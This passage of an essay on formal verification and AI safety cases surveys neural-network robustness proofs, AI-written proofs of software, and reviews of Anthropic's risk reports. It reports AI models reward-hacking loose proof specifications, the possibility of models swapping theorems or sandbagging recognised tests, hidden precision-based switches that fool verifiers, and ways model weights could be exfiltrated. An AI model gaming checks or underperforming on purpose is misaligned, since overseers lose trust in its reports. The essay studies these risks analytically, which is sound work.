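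This check takes milliseconds. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, mentions recent work that applied it to models with billions of parameters, so size alone is not a barrier when the property is simple enough. The method works well only if training has kept *L* small, which restricts what the network can learn. Dolcetti and colleagues cite research showing that training for certified robustness drastically reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. A developer whose customers compare models by their answers would be reluctant to accept that loss. The property also still concerns small distances, so for text it has the same weakness as the box.

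### Proofs based on how a network works

Another approach builds on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the procedure a network's parameters carry out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reasoned that someone who understands the procedure should be able to prove how well the network performs without running it on every input. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

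The networks had learned a simple method. The head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight it gives the next smaller integer, so the largest number dominates the average, and the head copies that number to the output.

Running a network on every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. Gross and colleagues found a proof that needed only about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. The proof is shorter because it considers only sequences with at most three different numbers and uses the structure of the head to extend the result to the rest. An even shorter proof used more of their understanding of the network and took about 2²¹ operations, but guaranteed an accuracy of only 70.2%.

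The guarantee weakens because the explanation is imperfect. The parameters contain small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof that doesn't examine them in detail must assume they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues identified this as a key challenge, because such errors can grow quickly from one part of a network to the next.

Later papers extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covered networks that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examined networks that add numbers as on a clock face. People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the first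 one's internal activity using a limited set of features. The main experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The method gave meaningful bounds within some layers, but for the whole model the errors were so large that the bound was useless.

Ladner and Althoff worked with similar stand-ins, which researchers use to identify which concepts are active inside a model. They proved limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the part of the model it represents, for any input in a given set. Most of their results are for GPT-2, but they also verified stand-ins for other models, including a Llama 3.2 model with about a billion parameters. Training one GPT-2 stand-in with verification in mind lowered the proven limit on its error by about 90%.

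They also propose a way to verify a whole model. Each block would have its own box of permitted inputs, and a verifier would prove that every input in one block's box produces an output inside the next block's box. Chained together, these results would cover the whole model. This resembles the modular proof of CompCert, in which each pass was proved separately. At present the boxes the verifier can handle are too small to connect. For the GPT-2 layer they examined most closely, the box was about five times too small.

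Better verifiers might not produce the proofs people want, because the models may lack the properties to be proved. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a dictionary synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed in 21% of cases. The many prompts that BEAVER found risky suggest the same problem in much larger models. A perfect verifier would often find a counterexample, and developers would have to build a different model before anyone could prove it safe.

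### Ideal arithmetic and real processors

Even a complete proof might not apply to the model that people use. The 2025 competition showed that rounding can make the same network give different answers on different computers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attacker can exploit these differences.

They hid a small calculation inside a network that recognises handwritten digits:

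2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The correct answer to (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1, but a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0 because it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. The researchers used the result as a switch in a network that classified 98.11% of test pictures correctly with 64-bit numbers but only 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Other switches depended on the order in which numbers were added. One network failed on a graphics processor that handled pictures one at a time, but worked when the same processor handled ten at once.

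All eight verifiers tested caught that particular network, but they all missed the switch based on precision and the hardest switch based on ordering. The ordering switch did not trigger on any of the computers tried. The verifiers correctly bounded what the network would do with exact arithmetic, so they had no bug in the usual sense, but real machines don't use exact arithmetic.

This matters for language models because companies usually process users' requests in groups whose size changes with demand. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking the results of neural networks, notes that software that merges or reschedules operations can also make the results vary. A proof would have to cover every order of operations that might occur, or the company would have to fix the order and probably give up some speed.

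Murray's results suggest that the danger is small for an honestly trained network. He looked for images that a formally verified tool had wrongly certified as robust. At the distances people normally use, he found none among the ordinary test images for three networks. After he tampered with the parameters of a digit classifier, it was still 98.33% accurate and the tool still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. This is a serious problem for someone who downloads a model from a stranger, but a smaller one for a developer verifying its own model.

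Lower precision makes rounding errors larger. In untampered networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less with 32-bit numbers, but at distances of up to nine thousandths with 16-bit numbers. Developers commonly run language models at 16 bits or fewer. Murray also developed a remedy that calculates how far rounding can move the outputs and requires a correspondingly larger gap between the scores. It works quickly on small networks of a simple type, but nobody has shown that it works for transformers.

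### What would show that scale is no longer the obstacle

A convincing result would be a proof about an entire language model in current use, with billions of parameters and its normal attention and normalisation, that covers a set of texts far too large to test. The property should be easy to state, so that a failure could not be blamed on the specification. Suppose a model reads web pages for a user and can also delete the user's files. The property might be:

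for every web page *t* of at most 1,000 tokens, the model's response to *t* does not contain the delete command

The proof would also have to hold for the arithmetic of the hardware that runs the model. A smaller first step would be to connect Ladner and Althoff's boxes through all 12 blocks of GPT-2. A verifier that reliably found counterexamples for models that lack the property, and proved it for models that have it, would also show that scale was no longer the problem.

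If developers then ignored such a verifier, cost or culture would be the natural explanation, except that they may have little need for this proof because an ordinary program placed between the model and the files can already block the delete command. They would have a stronger reason to want proofs of properties that no outside program can check, but those are usually the hardest to specify.

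## Whether cheap, AI-written proofs change what gets verified

People have known how to verify ordinary programs for decades, but few could do the work, and it took them years. Since 2025, language models have done a growing share of this work. Proofs have become much cheaper while harm remains as hard to specify as before, so recent events are a useful test of the economic explanation. If it is right, companies should now be verifying more software.

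### Why proof suits an unreliable author

A language model's mistake in a program may go unnoticed for years. If it makes a mistake in a formal proof, the proof assistant rejects the proof and reports the step that failed, and the model can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

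If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (*q*), at least one of a hundred independent attempts will succeed 99.4% of the time. Repeated attempts would be useless for legal advice, because nobody could tell which of the hundred answers was right. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) mentions a system that tried up to 25,600 candidate proofs for its hardest problems. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may get stuck in the same place every time, so better systems feed the error messages back to the model and split a hard proof into smaller ones.

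An AI system can write a proof that has no invalid steps but doesn't prove the intended theorem. Proof assistants let an author assume extra axioms or leave gaps to fill in later, which in Lean are marked with the word "sorry". A system that can edit the theorem could also replace it with an easier one. Anyone who accepts a machine-written proof should check for all three, which takes little time and doesn't require reading the proof.

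People still have to supply the specification and the assumptions about the machine. Kleppmann thinks this is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, and he is probably right for most programs. But writing a specification can be slow even in mathematics. Tan cites a project in which a team of expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of one theorem into Lean.

### From short programs to Fermat's Last Theorem

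The 2025 vericoding benchmark tested whether language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 27% of the problems in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 82% in Dafny (a language built for verification). Dafny and Verus pass routine logic to automatic solvers, while a Lean proof usually must spell out more steps. The problems also differed between languages, so the differences in success rates don't reflect the tools alone.

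Around that time, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported with surprise that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps without help, though it still needed a person as its "project manager". Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives a rough idea of how much changed after that. The company verifies critical parts of a blockchain, and one of its proofs took four person-weeks in July 2025. About a year later, the company guessed that agents could do more than 95% of the same work, which would leave about one day for a person.

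Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is a much larger example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians at Imperial College London had been leading an effort since 2024 to formalize the proof in Lean, and people expected it to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents completed a Lean proof in 11 days in August 2026. They proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and produced about six billion tokens of output.

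The agents' first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed because they lost track of what they had done. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a map of all the statements and showed which ones still needed proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. Agents usually checked whether an intermediate statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. The finished proof has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent programs checked it.

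The result shows how little work proving now takes, but the goal was easy to specify. It fitted on one line and every mathematician agreed on what it meant, which is rarely true of a goal for software.

### What Anthropic and Theorem proved about 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem, a formal methods company, found a large supply of verification goals that programmers had already written. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes libraries by running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes whatever bytes it receives to part of a library.

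The team turned such tests into theorems. For a test program *p*, the theorem has this form:

for every input *b* smaller than 64 MB, *p* run on *b* exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion

An assertion is a check that the programmer expects always to succeed. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs below 64 MB, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs, and the small core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

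Every theorem is about a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. The program runs as a single thread and loads no other code while it runs. The proof therefore doesn't cover errors caused by threads interfering with one another, and it doesn't cover faulty hardware. Most servers use other kinds of processor, for which the compiler produces different instructions, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to the copies of these libraries on those servers. An application may also call functions that the fuzz test never calls. For some libraries, Claude first had to repair the code, and the theorem holds only for the repaired version.

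The bugs found while trying to prove code correct may be as valuable as the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that this work exposed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The bug in TimSort was found the same way.

A program can satisfy one of these theorems and still do the wrong thing. For example, a library that checks digital signatures could accept a forged one and exit normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) concerns such errors, where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. These errors rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. Someone would have to write the rules down before anyone could prove that the software follows them.

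The project went further in a few places where it had more to work from. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard. The project also produced an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal specification of Python's behaviour. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on this interpreter and on the standard one, which helped to check the specification itself, something no proof could do. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the 850 or so disagreements were known edge cases.

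Other teams are also proving properties of compiled code, so their proofs don't have to assume the compiler is correct. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the usual architecture for servers and laptops. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V. Experts guided the AI models that did the work.

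### Why lines of proof are a poor measure

The 123 libraries needed about 180 million lines of proof, roughly 1,100 times as many as the seL4 team wrote by hand. This ratio does not show how much more work Claude did. Heiser warned against such comparisons in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), after reading a paper that ranked verified systems by lines of proof per line of code. For example, proving only that a sorting routine's output is in order takes much less work than proving that it also contains the right items, although the code is identical.

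The size of the specification matters more. Heiser cites research that found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement to be proved. The table lists his figures, in thousands of lines, for seL4 and three other verified systems. The last column shows proof size divided by the square of specification size.

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof / code | Proof / specification² |
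|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

seL4 has the most laborious proof of the four systems by the usual ratio, but it ranks second best in the last column. Only Ironclad, which relied on automatic solvers, did better. The other two systems, whose proofs were also written by hand, did worse. Four systems are too few to establish a law, as Heiser acknowledges, but they are enough to discredit the usual ratio.

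The square rule also explains why the libraries were relatively easy to verify. If a specification splits into *k* independent parts of equal size, the total effort falls to about 1/*k*. The 239 test programs are separate problems, each with the same short property. seL4's parts are too interdependent to be split this way. Heiser saw no realistic chance of automatic solvers soon verifying anything as complex. Language models mostly write step-by-step proofs, as the seL4 team did, so their successes don't strictly contradict him.

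Google's work on the messaging app Signal shows that AI-written proofs can also establish difficult properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about the unmodified machine code of Signal's main library. One property is forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. Another is that a conversation becomes private again after an intruder loses access. An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and other agents then wrote the proofs on their own.

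The proofs about Signal run to 6.5 million lines but rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. A sceptical reader therefore has to examine only about one line in 250, although those 26,000 lines are still more than three times the length of the C code that the original seL4 proof covered.

### The specification becomes the bottleneck

A proof of zlib from early 2026 illustrates what can go wrong when the proving is easy. A general-purpose AI translated the compression library into Lean and proved, among other things, that decompression undoes compression. kirancodes.me, a programmer's blog, quotes the theorem. For any *data* under a gigabyte and any compression *level*:

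decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

Taken alone, this would also hold for a program that returned its input unchanged. It also doesn't cover files the compressor could never have produced, which are the files an attacker would send.

jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a weekend in which a Claude agent attacked a Lean program with correctness proofs. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, and the other was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on. The post emphasises that both bugs lay outside what the proofs cover. Fonseca and colleagues had found the same pattern in handmade proofs nine years earlier.

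AI systems can also exploit a weak specification. Tan trained models to write verified Dafny programs and rewarded them whenever the verifier accepted the result. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but much of the improvement was false. The verifier worked correctly, but many specifications were too loose, and the models had learned to satisfy them without solving the intended problem, just as a sorting routine can satisfy a loose specification by returning an empty list. After removing the faulty problems, Tan achieved a more genuine improvement, from 9.7% to 31.1%.

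Experts make specification errors too, if one disputed account is right. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges that the formal specification of a verified cryptographic library had computed a different function from the official standard since its first version in 2024. Checking the proof would normally have exposed the mismatch between the specification and the code, but the developers had told the tool to accept that module's proof without checking it. Cryspen, the company behind the library, has published a response.

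Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification and to choosing the right model of the software. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in saying that customers still need experts, but their example supports them. The head of Anthropic's Claude Code had asked a model to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, and a few short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding them doesn't show whether the code is correct.

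DARPA's PROVERS programme aims to let engineers without training in formal methods build a high-assurance system and keep its proofs valid as the code changes. The team at Collins, for example, aims to turn plain-language requirements into verified code. This would remove much of the specialist labour, but an engineer would still have to decide whether the formal version of a requirement matches what was intended, which is hard for someone who can't read the formal version.

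### Where the new proofs are going

Most of the new work is on components that many other programs depend on. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs for a cryptographic library used in operating systems and cloud services. Galois' *High Voltage* project aims to verify the Linux code for WireGuard, which encrypts traffic between computers, in days or weeks instead of person-years. Amazon has verified Cedar, a language for specifying who may use which resources. ARIA's programme has also moved towards verified software.

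AI companies use the kinds of components these proofs cover to store models, serve them to customers and confine the agents built on them. The proofs therefore help secure the systems around a model, but they rarely address how the model itself will behave.

A company that wants to protect a model's weights, the parameters a thief would need to run a copy, could put them on a server that runs seL4, in one partition with the program that runs the model. A second partition would handle internet traffic, and the two could exchange only requests and answers. An attacker who took over the second partition would be in the same position as the HACMS red team inside the camera computer. The kernel would prevent any code the attacker ran there from reading the memory that held the weights.

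This would be real protection, but with large gaps. The seL4 proofs don't cover timing, the multiprocessor version of the kernel, or misbehaving devices with direct access to memory. The last two omissions matter because large models run on many processors and graphics chips. A thief with an administrator's stolen password also wouldn't need to break the kernel, because the kernel would correctly grant the access that the password allows.

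An attacker might also get the weights out through the permitted channel by disguising them as answers. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up two terabytes. A service that holds 10,000 conversations at once, at 50 tokens a second each and about 4 bytes per token, sends out 2 megabytes a second. Sending all the weights at that rate would take about 12 days. A verified program could enforce a limit on outgoing data, which is easy to specify, but the limit would have to be high enough to allow real customers' traffic.

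Suppose a customer asks a model how to make a nerve agent and the model explains. Every verified component has still worked correctly. The kernel kept the partitions separate, the cryptography protected the message, and the answer arrived unaltered.

### Checking a chatbot's answers against written rules

Amazon Web Services sells a product that gets closer to a model's behaviour. Its automated reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025, compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. The customer uploads a document, and a language model translates it into logical rules, which somebody at the company should then review. Suppose a leave policy becomes:

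eligible if and only if full-time and months employed ≥ 12

A full-time employee who joined eight months ago asks whether they are eligible for leave, and the chatbot says yes. The product translates the question and the answer into the same logical terms. A solver then finds that "full-time", "8 months" and "eligible" can't all be true under the rule, and the product flags the answer as invalid. If the employee hadn't mentioned a start date, the solver could neither prove nor refute the answer, and the chatbot could ask for the date.

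The solver's step is as reliable as any other formal reasoning, but language models do the translations on either side, so Amazon advertises a measured accuracy of up to 99%. At 99%, about 10,000 of every million verdicts would be wrong. Each check also covers only one answer, so it doesn't prove anything about what the chatbot will say next.

Solver-based checks are useful where an organisation already has exact rules, for example on refunds, insurance or leave. Organisations usually have no such rules to upload for a question about chemistry or a request for political slogans. A company could write a rule against helping with weapons, but a language model would still have to decide what counts as "helps with weapons", and the solver could add little.

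### What the falling price has changed so far

Uptake in software rose quickly once proofs became cheaper, as the economic view predicts. Keles, a software engineering researcher who had predicted this in December 2025, writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that AI has made formal verification mainstream, and mentions a surge in new companies. The cultural view explains these events less well. Kleppmann had expected habits to become the main obstacle once the technology was ready, but some leading AI companies took up proof within a year. They seem to have had no objection in principle to evidence that covers every case.

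As proofs became cheaper, AI systems also became much better at finding and exploiting bugs, which made proofs worth more. Keles points out that verification has become more economically valuable as well as easier. Nobody can tell from the past year alone how much of the new interest comes from lower costs and how much from fear of attack. Both causes are economic, but if fear is the main one, cheap proofs will spread mainly to software that attackers target.

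It is also unclear how many users wanted the new proofs. Anthropic and Google chose the libraries and did the proving themselves, and both benefit from showing what their models can do. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, by astrangeattractor, lists as a separate obstacle that people may not adopt existing verified code. Demand would be clearer if library maintainers reran the proofs with every new release and refused changes that broke them. Microsoft, Amazon and Category Labs provide somewhat stronger evidence of demand, since they verified software that their own businesses depend on.

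The choice of targets fits the view that specification is the main obstacle. People first used cheap, AI-written proofs where someone had already written down what to prove, in a fuzz test, a published standard or the definition of a secure protocol. Galois had predicted this for compilers, parsers and cryptography. Cheaper proofs have produced nothing comparable for the behaviour of large models. The AI companies had the provers, the money and a strong interest in the result, so cost doesn't explain this well. Cost explains much better why so little of the software around the models had proofs before 2026, though it is quickly ceasing to be a reason to go without them.

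## Whether safety cases can carry weight without proof

Proofs that take little effort can protect the software around a model, but a developer still has to decide whether the model itself is safe enough to release. For that decision, AI companies and government institutes have turned most visibly to the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. A developer can start writing one without a formal specification of harm, but the evidence then consists mostly of tests and expert judgement, and people disagree about how much confidence such an argument deserves.

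### From reactors to railways

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Britain began requiring them for offshore oil in 1992, four years after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people. A European railway standard and the main safety standard for car electronics also require them, as Hobbs (2015) notes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*.

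Regulators who rely on safety cases usually set goals instead of detailed rules, such as a required pipe thickness. Under the British approach, the operator must make each risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop only when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operator must then explain how it met that goal. Setting goals suits new technology, for which nobody yet knows the right detailed rules, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives this flexibility as a main reason to use safety cases for large models. The approach also gives the person writing the case a lot of freedom.

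A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Suppose a hotel claims that guests on the top floor can escape a fire. Its evidence is that a fire door survived an hour in a test furnace. Its argument is that the same type of door is fitted on every landing and that everyone can get out in ten minutes. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail, such as staff wedging the doors open in summer. If they did, the furnace result would still be true, but it would no longer support the claim. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed a method called Assurance 2.0, want people who write safety cases to search for defeaters deliberately and record how they dealt with each one.

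### A small case for a language model

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model cannot give substantial help to someone trying to grow a certain dangerous virus. The developer first has to say what "substantial" means, and settles on this claim:

the model, as offered on the developer's website, raises an untrained person's chance of growing the virus by less than 5 percentage points

The table gives the steps of an imaginary case for this claim.

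| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Growing the virus involves a procedure that untrained people nearly always get wrong | Interviews with virologists |
| The model doesn't know how to do that procedure | A poor score on 200 questions written by experts |
| The test brought out the best the model can do | Two weeks of trying different prompts and tools |
| People who have the model do little better than people who don't | A trial with a harmless virus, in which 3 of 60 people succeeded with the model and 1 of 60 without it |
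| The public uses the same model that the developer tested | Release records |

Every step has defeaters, or reasons it might not hold. The virologists may not have thought of every route, and an attacker might hire a technician to do the difficult procedure. The claim also covers only untrained people. A biology student who needs help with one procedure may be more dangerous than a complete beginner, but the case includes nothing about such students.

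A model that scores poorly on written questions might still be able to look at a photograph of a failed culture and suggest what went wrong. Two weeks of trying prompts is also very little compared with what thousands of users will try over the following year. A capable model might also get answers wrong on purpose if it recognised the test.

The trial can't rule out an increase twice as large as the claim allows. The groups differed by only 3.3 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to +10 points. If the success rates stayed the same, the developer would need nearly 900 people in each group to rule out an increase of 5 points. Volunteers may also try less hard than someone who wants the virus.

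The last step may stop being true a month after release, when the developer gives the model a new search tool.

If the developer were 95% sure of each of the first three steps, and the doubts were unrelated, it would be only about 86% sure that all three were true. The trial partly makes up for this lower confidence, because its result doesn't depend on whether the virologists picked the right procedure. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any technique for calculating confidence in a whole case in this way gives trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these techniques usually offer one example with a plausible answer.

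The attack was still useful because the developer now knows that it needs a larger trial, some trained participants, and a new test after each upgrade. The developer would not have learned this from the statement "our tests found no serious risk".

### What remains when a model becomes capable

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument, and describe three others for models that could do serious harm. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards would stop the harm even if the model or its user attempted it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model won't cause a catastrophe even though it could. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to AI advisers that have earned enough trust to judge whether the system is safe.

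These arguments are harder to support than an inability argument. A developer whose model could help grow the virus might argue that filters block such requests. It would then have to show that the filters withstand determined attackers and are always on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the second condition can fail on a large scale. A trustworthiness argument is even harder to support, because it depends on what the model would do in untested situations.

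### From proposals to published reports

Clymer and colleagues published their framework in March 2024. "Safety cases for frontier AI" followed in October and asked developers to state the objectives a system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic the same year. According to Feakins and colleagues, its researchers have since written a template for arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks and sketched a control argument. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

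Anthropic has published the fullest examples. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025), put the risk of catastrophe from the company's models acting contrary to its intentions at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published two reviews with it, one by its own staff and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. More reports followed in 2026.

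Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part is organised much like a safety case, with eight main claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It also claims to have considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, but lists some doubts, for example that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

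Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four weaker claims about its experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Several weak arguments can legitimately add up to a strong one if they can fail separately. Suppose the chance of misalignment starts at 20%, and three observations are each five times as likely if the model is well behaved. The chance falls to about 0.2% if the observations are independent, but may fall only to about 5% if they all depend on one assumption that would be false for a misaligned model. The claims about earlier models and about tests of the current ones both depend on the assumption that a badly misaligned model would have shown signs that somebody noticed.

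### A conclusion accepted and an argument rejected

METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

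Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

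The reviewers were consistent in accepting the conclusion while rejecting much of the argument, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whether or not it is misaligned. In effect, they relied on an inability argument, and the parts of the case about trustworthiness and control added little. The inability argument weakens as models become more capable. If it fails for the next model, the case will have to rest on the remaining arguments, which the reviewers did not think were enough to support the conclusion in 2026.

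METR's other reviews of Anthropic's reports follow a similar pattern. METR agreed with the conclusion of the 2025 pilot. In March, METR (2026) raised problems with the reasoning in a report on Claude Opus 4.6, including the possibility that the model had recognised some tests. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but did not think Anthropic had adequately supported that conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

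These reviews are the best evidence that a written argument is useful. Because Anthropic broke its reasoning into claims instead of merely announcing that the risk was low, the reviewers could identify the claims that failed, and Anthropic's staff now know which evidence they lack. The reviews also show that the argument did not yet adequately support its conclusion. A regulator who accepted a reactor's safety case only because of a consideration that would soon disappear would ask for a new case before the operator raised the power.

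Readers outside METR can examine much less. METR had much better access for a related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds are missing. They still have to trust METR's interpretation, even though METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

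In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues more radically that outsiders should spend less effort checking safety cases and more on producing and publishing evidence, as scientists do. This is because she thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Publishing would let rival companies copy methods that work, and let other scientists judge whether the evaluators were any good.

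This is a good reason not to treat a safety case as an item on an auditor's checklist. But it still needs both evidence and arguments. In the virus example, looking for flaws in the argument showed which trial to run. Without an argument, nobody can tell whether the test results cover the risk.

### What a safety engineer would ask for

Feakins and colleagues come from the engineering tradition that AI developers took safety cases from, and they think the developers left out most of it. Their main complaint is that the AI literature mostly describes a safety case as an argument that developers write for a finished model when they decide whether to release it. In the older industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they scrap the machine.

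Aircraft engineers make specific choices throughout the design to reduce specific dangers, then use tests, such as firing birds into engines, to confirm that those choices worked. Not crashing during testing isn't enough to show that an aircraft is safe. An equivalent safety case for a language model would explain, for example, which dangerous material the developer removed from the training data and why it rejected a design whose reasoning would be harder to read.

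Feakins and colleagues also find mistakes in how safety cases are constructed. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results are enough. Other papers count only very large harms, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask how this approach treats a fault that exists but has not yet caused harm on that scale, since a system that misunderstood its goal would be equally faulty however much harm resulted.

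AI developers also work under different institutions. A car maker can derive requirements from an international standard, and an offshore operator has a legal duty to produce a safety case. AI developers have mostly set their own thresholds under voluntary commitments. Anthropic's August report includes updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the changes, but a nuclear inspector would closely question an operator that rewrote its own limits between two safety cases.

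Part of this criticism no longer applies to the best current practice. Anthropic's report covers how the company trained its models as well as how they performed in tests, and Feakins and colleagues were writing mainly about papers from 2024 and 2025. As a remedy, they offer a model case about weapons and deceptive models, with arguments for development, release and later monitoring, but they fill it with findings from published research and do not apply it to a real product. The remedy is also limited because, while an engine designer can explain why a thicker blade survives a bird strike, a developer can record every training decision and still not know why the finished network behaves as it does.

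The principle of making risk as low as reasonably practicable doesn't transfer easily either. Feakins and colleagues note that if a deployment had even a tiny chance of destroying humanity, the harm would seem to be infinite, and they suggest that the principle eases this problem. It is hard to see how, because if the harm really counts as infinite, no precaution can be grossly disproportionate to it, and a developer following the principle could never stop adding precautions and release the model. Someone has to decide what probability is tolerable, and in older industries the company's own chief executive doesn't usually make that decision.

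### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod is a strong warning about safety cases, because the aircraft had one. It caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe in his speech *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013).

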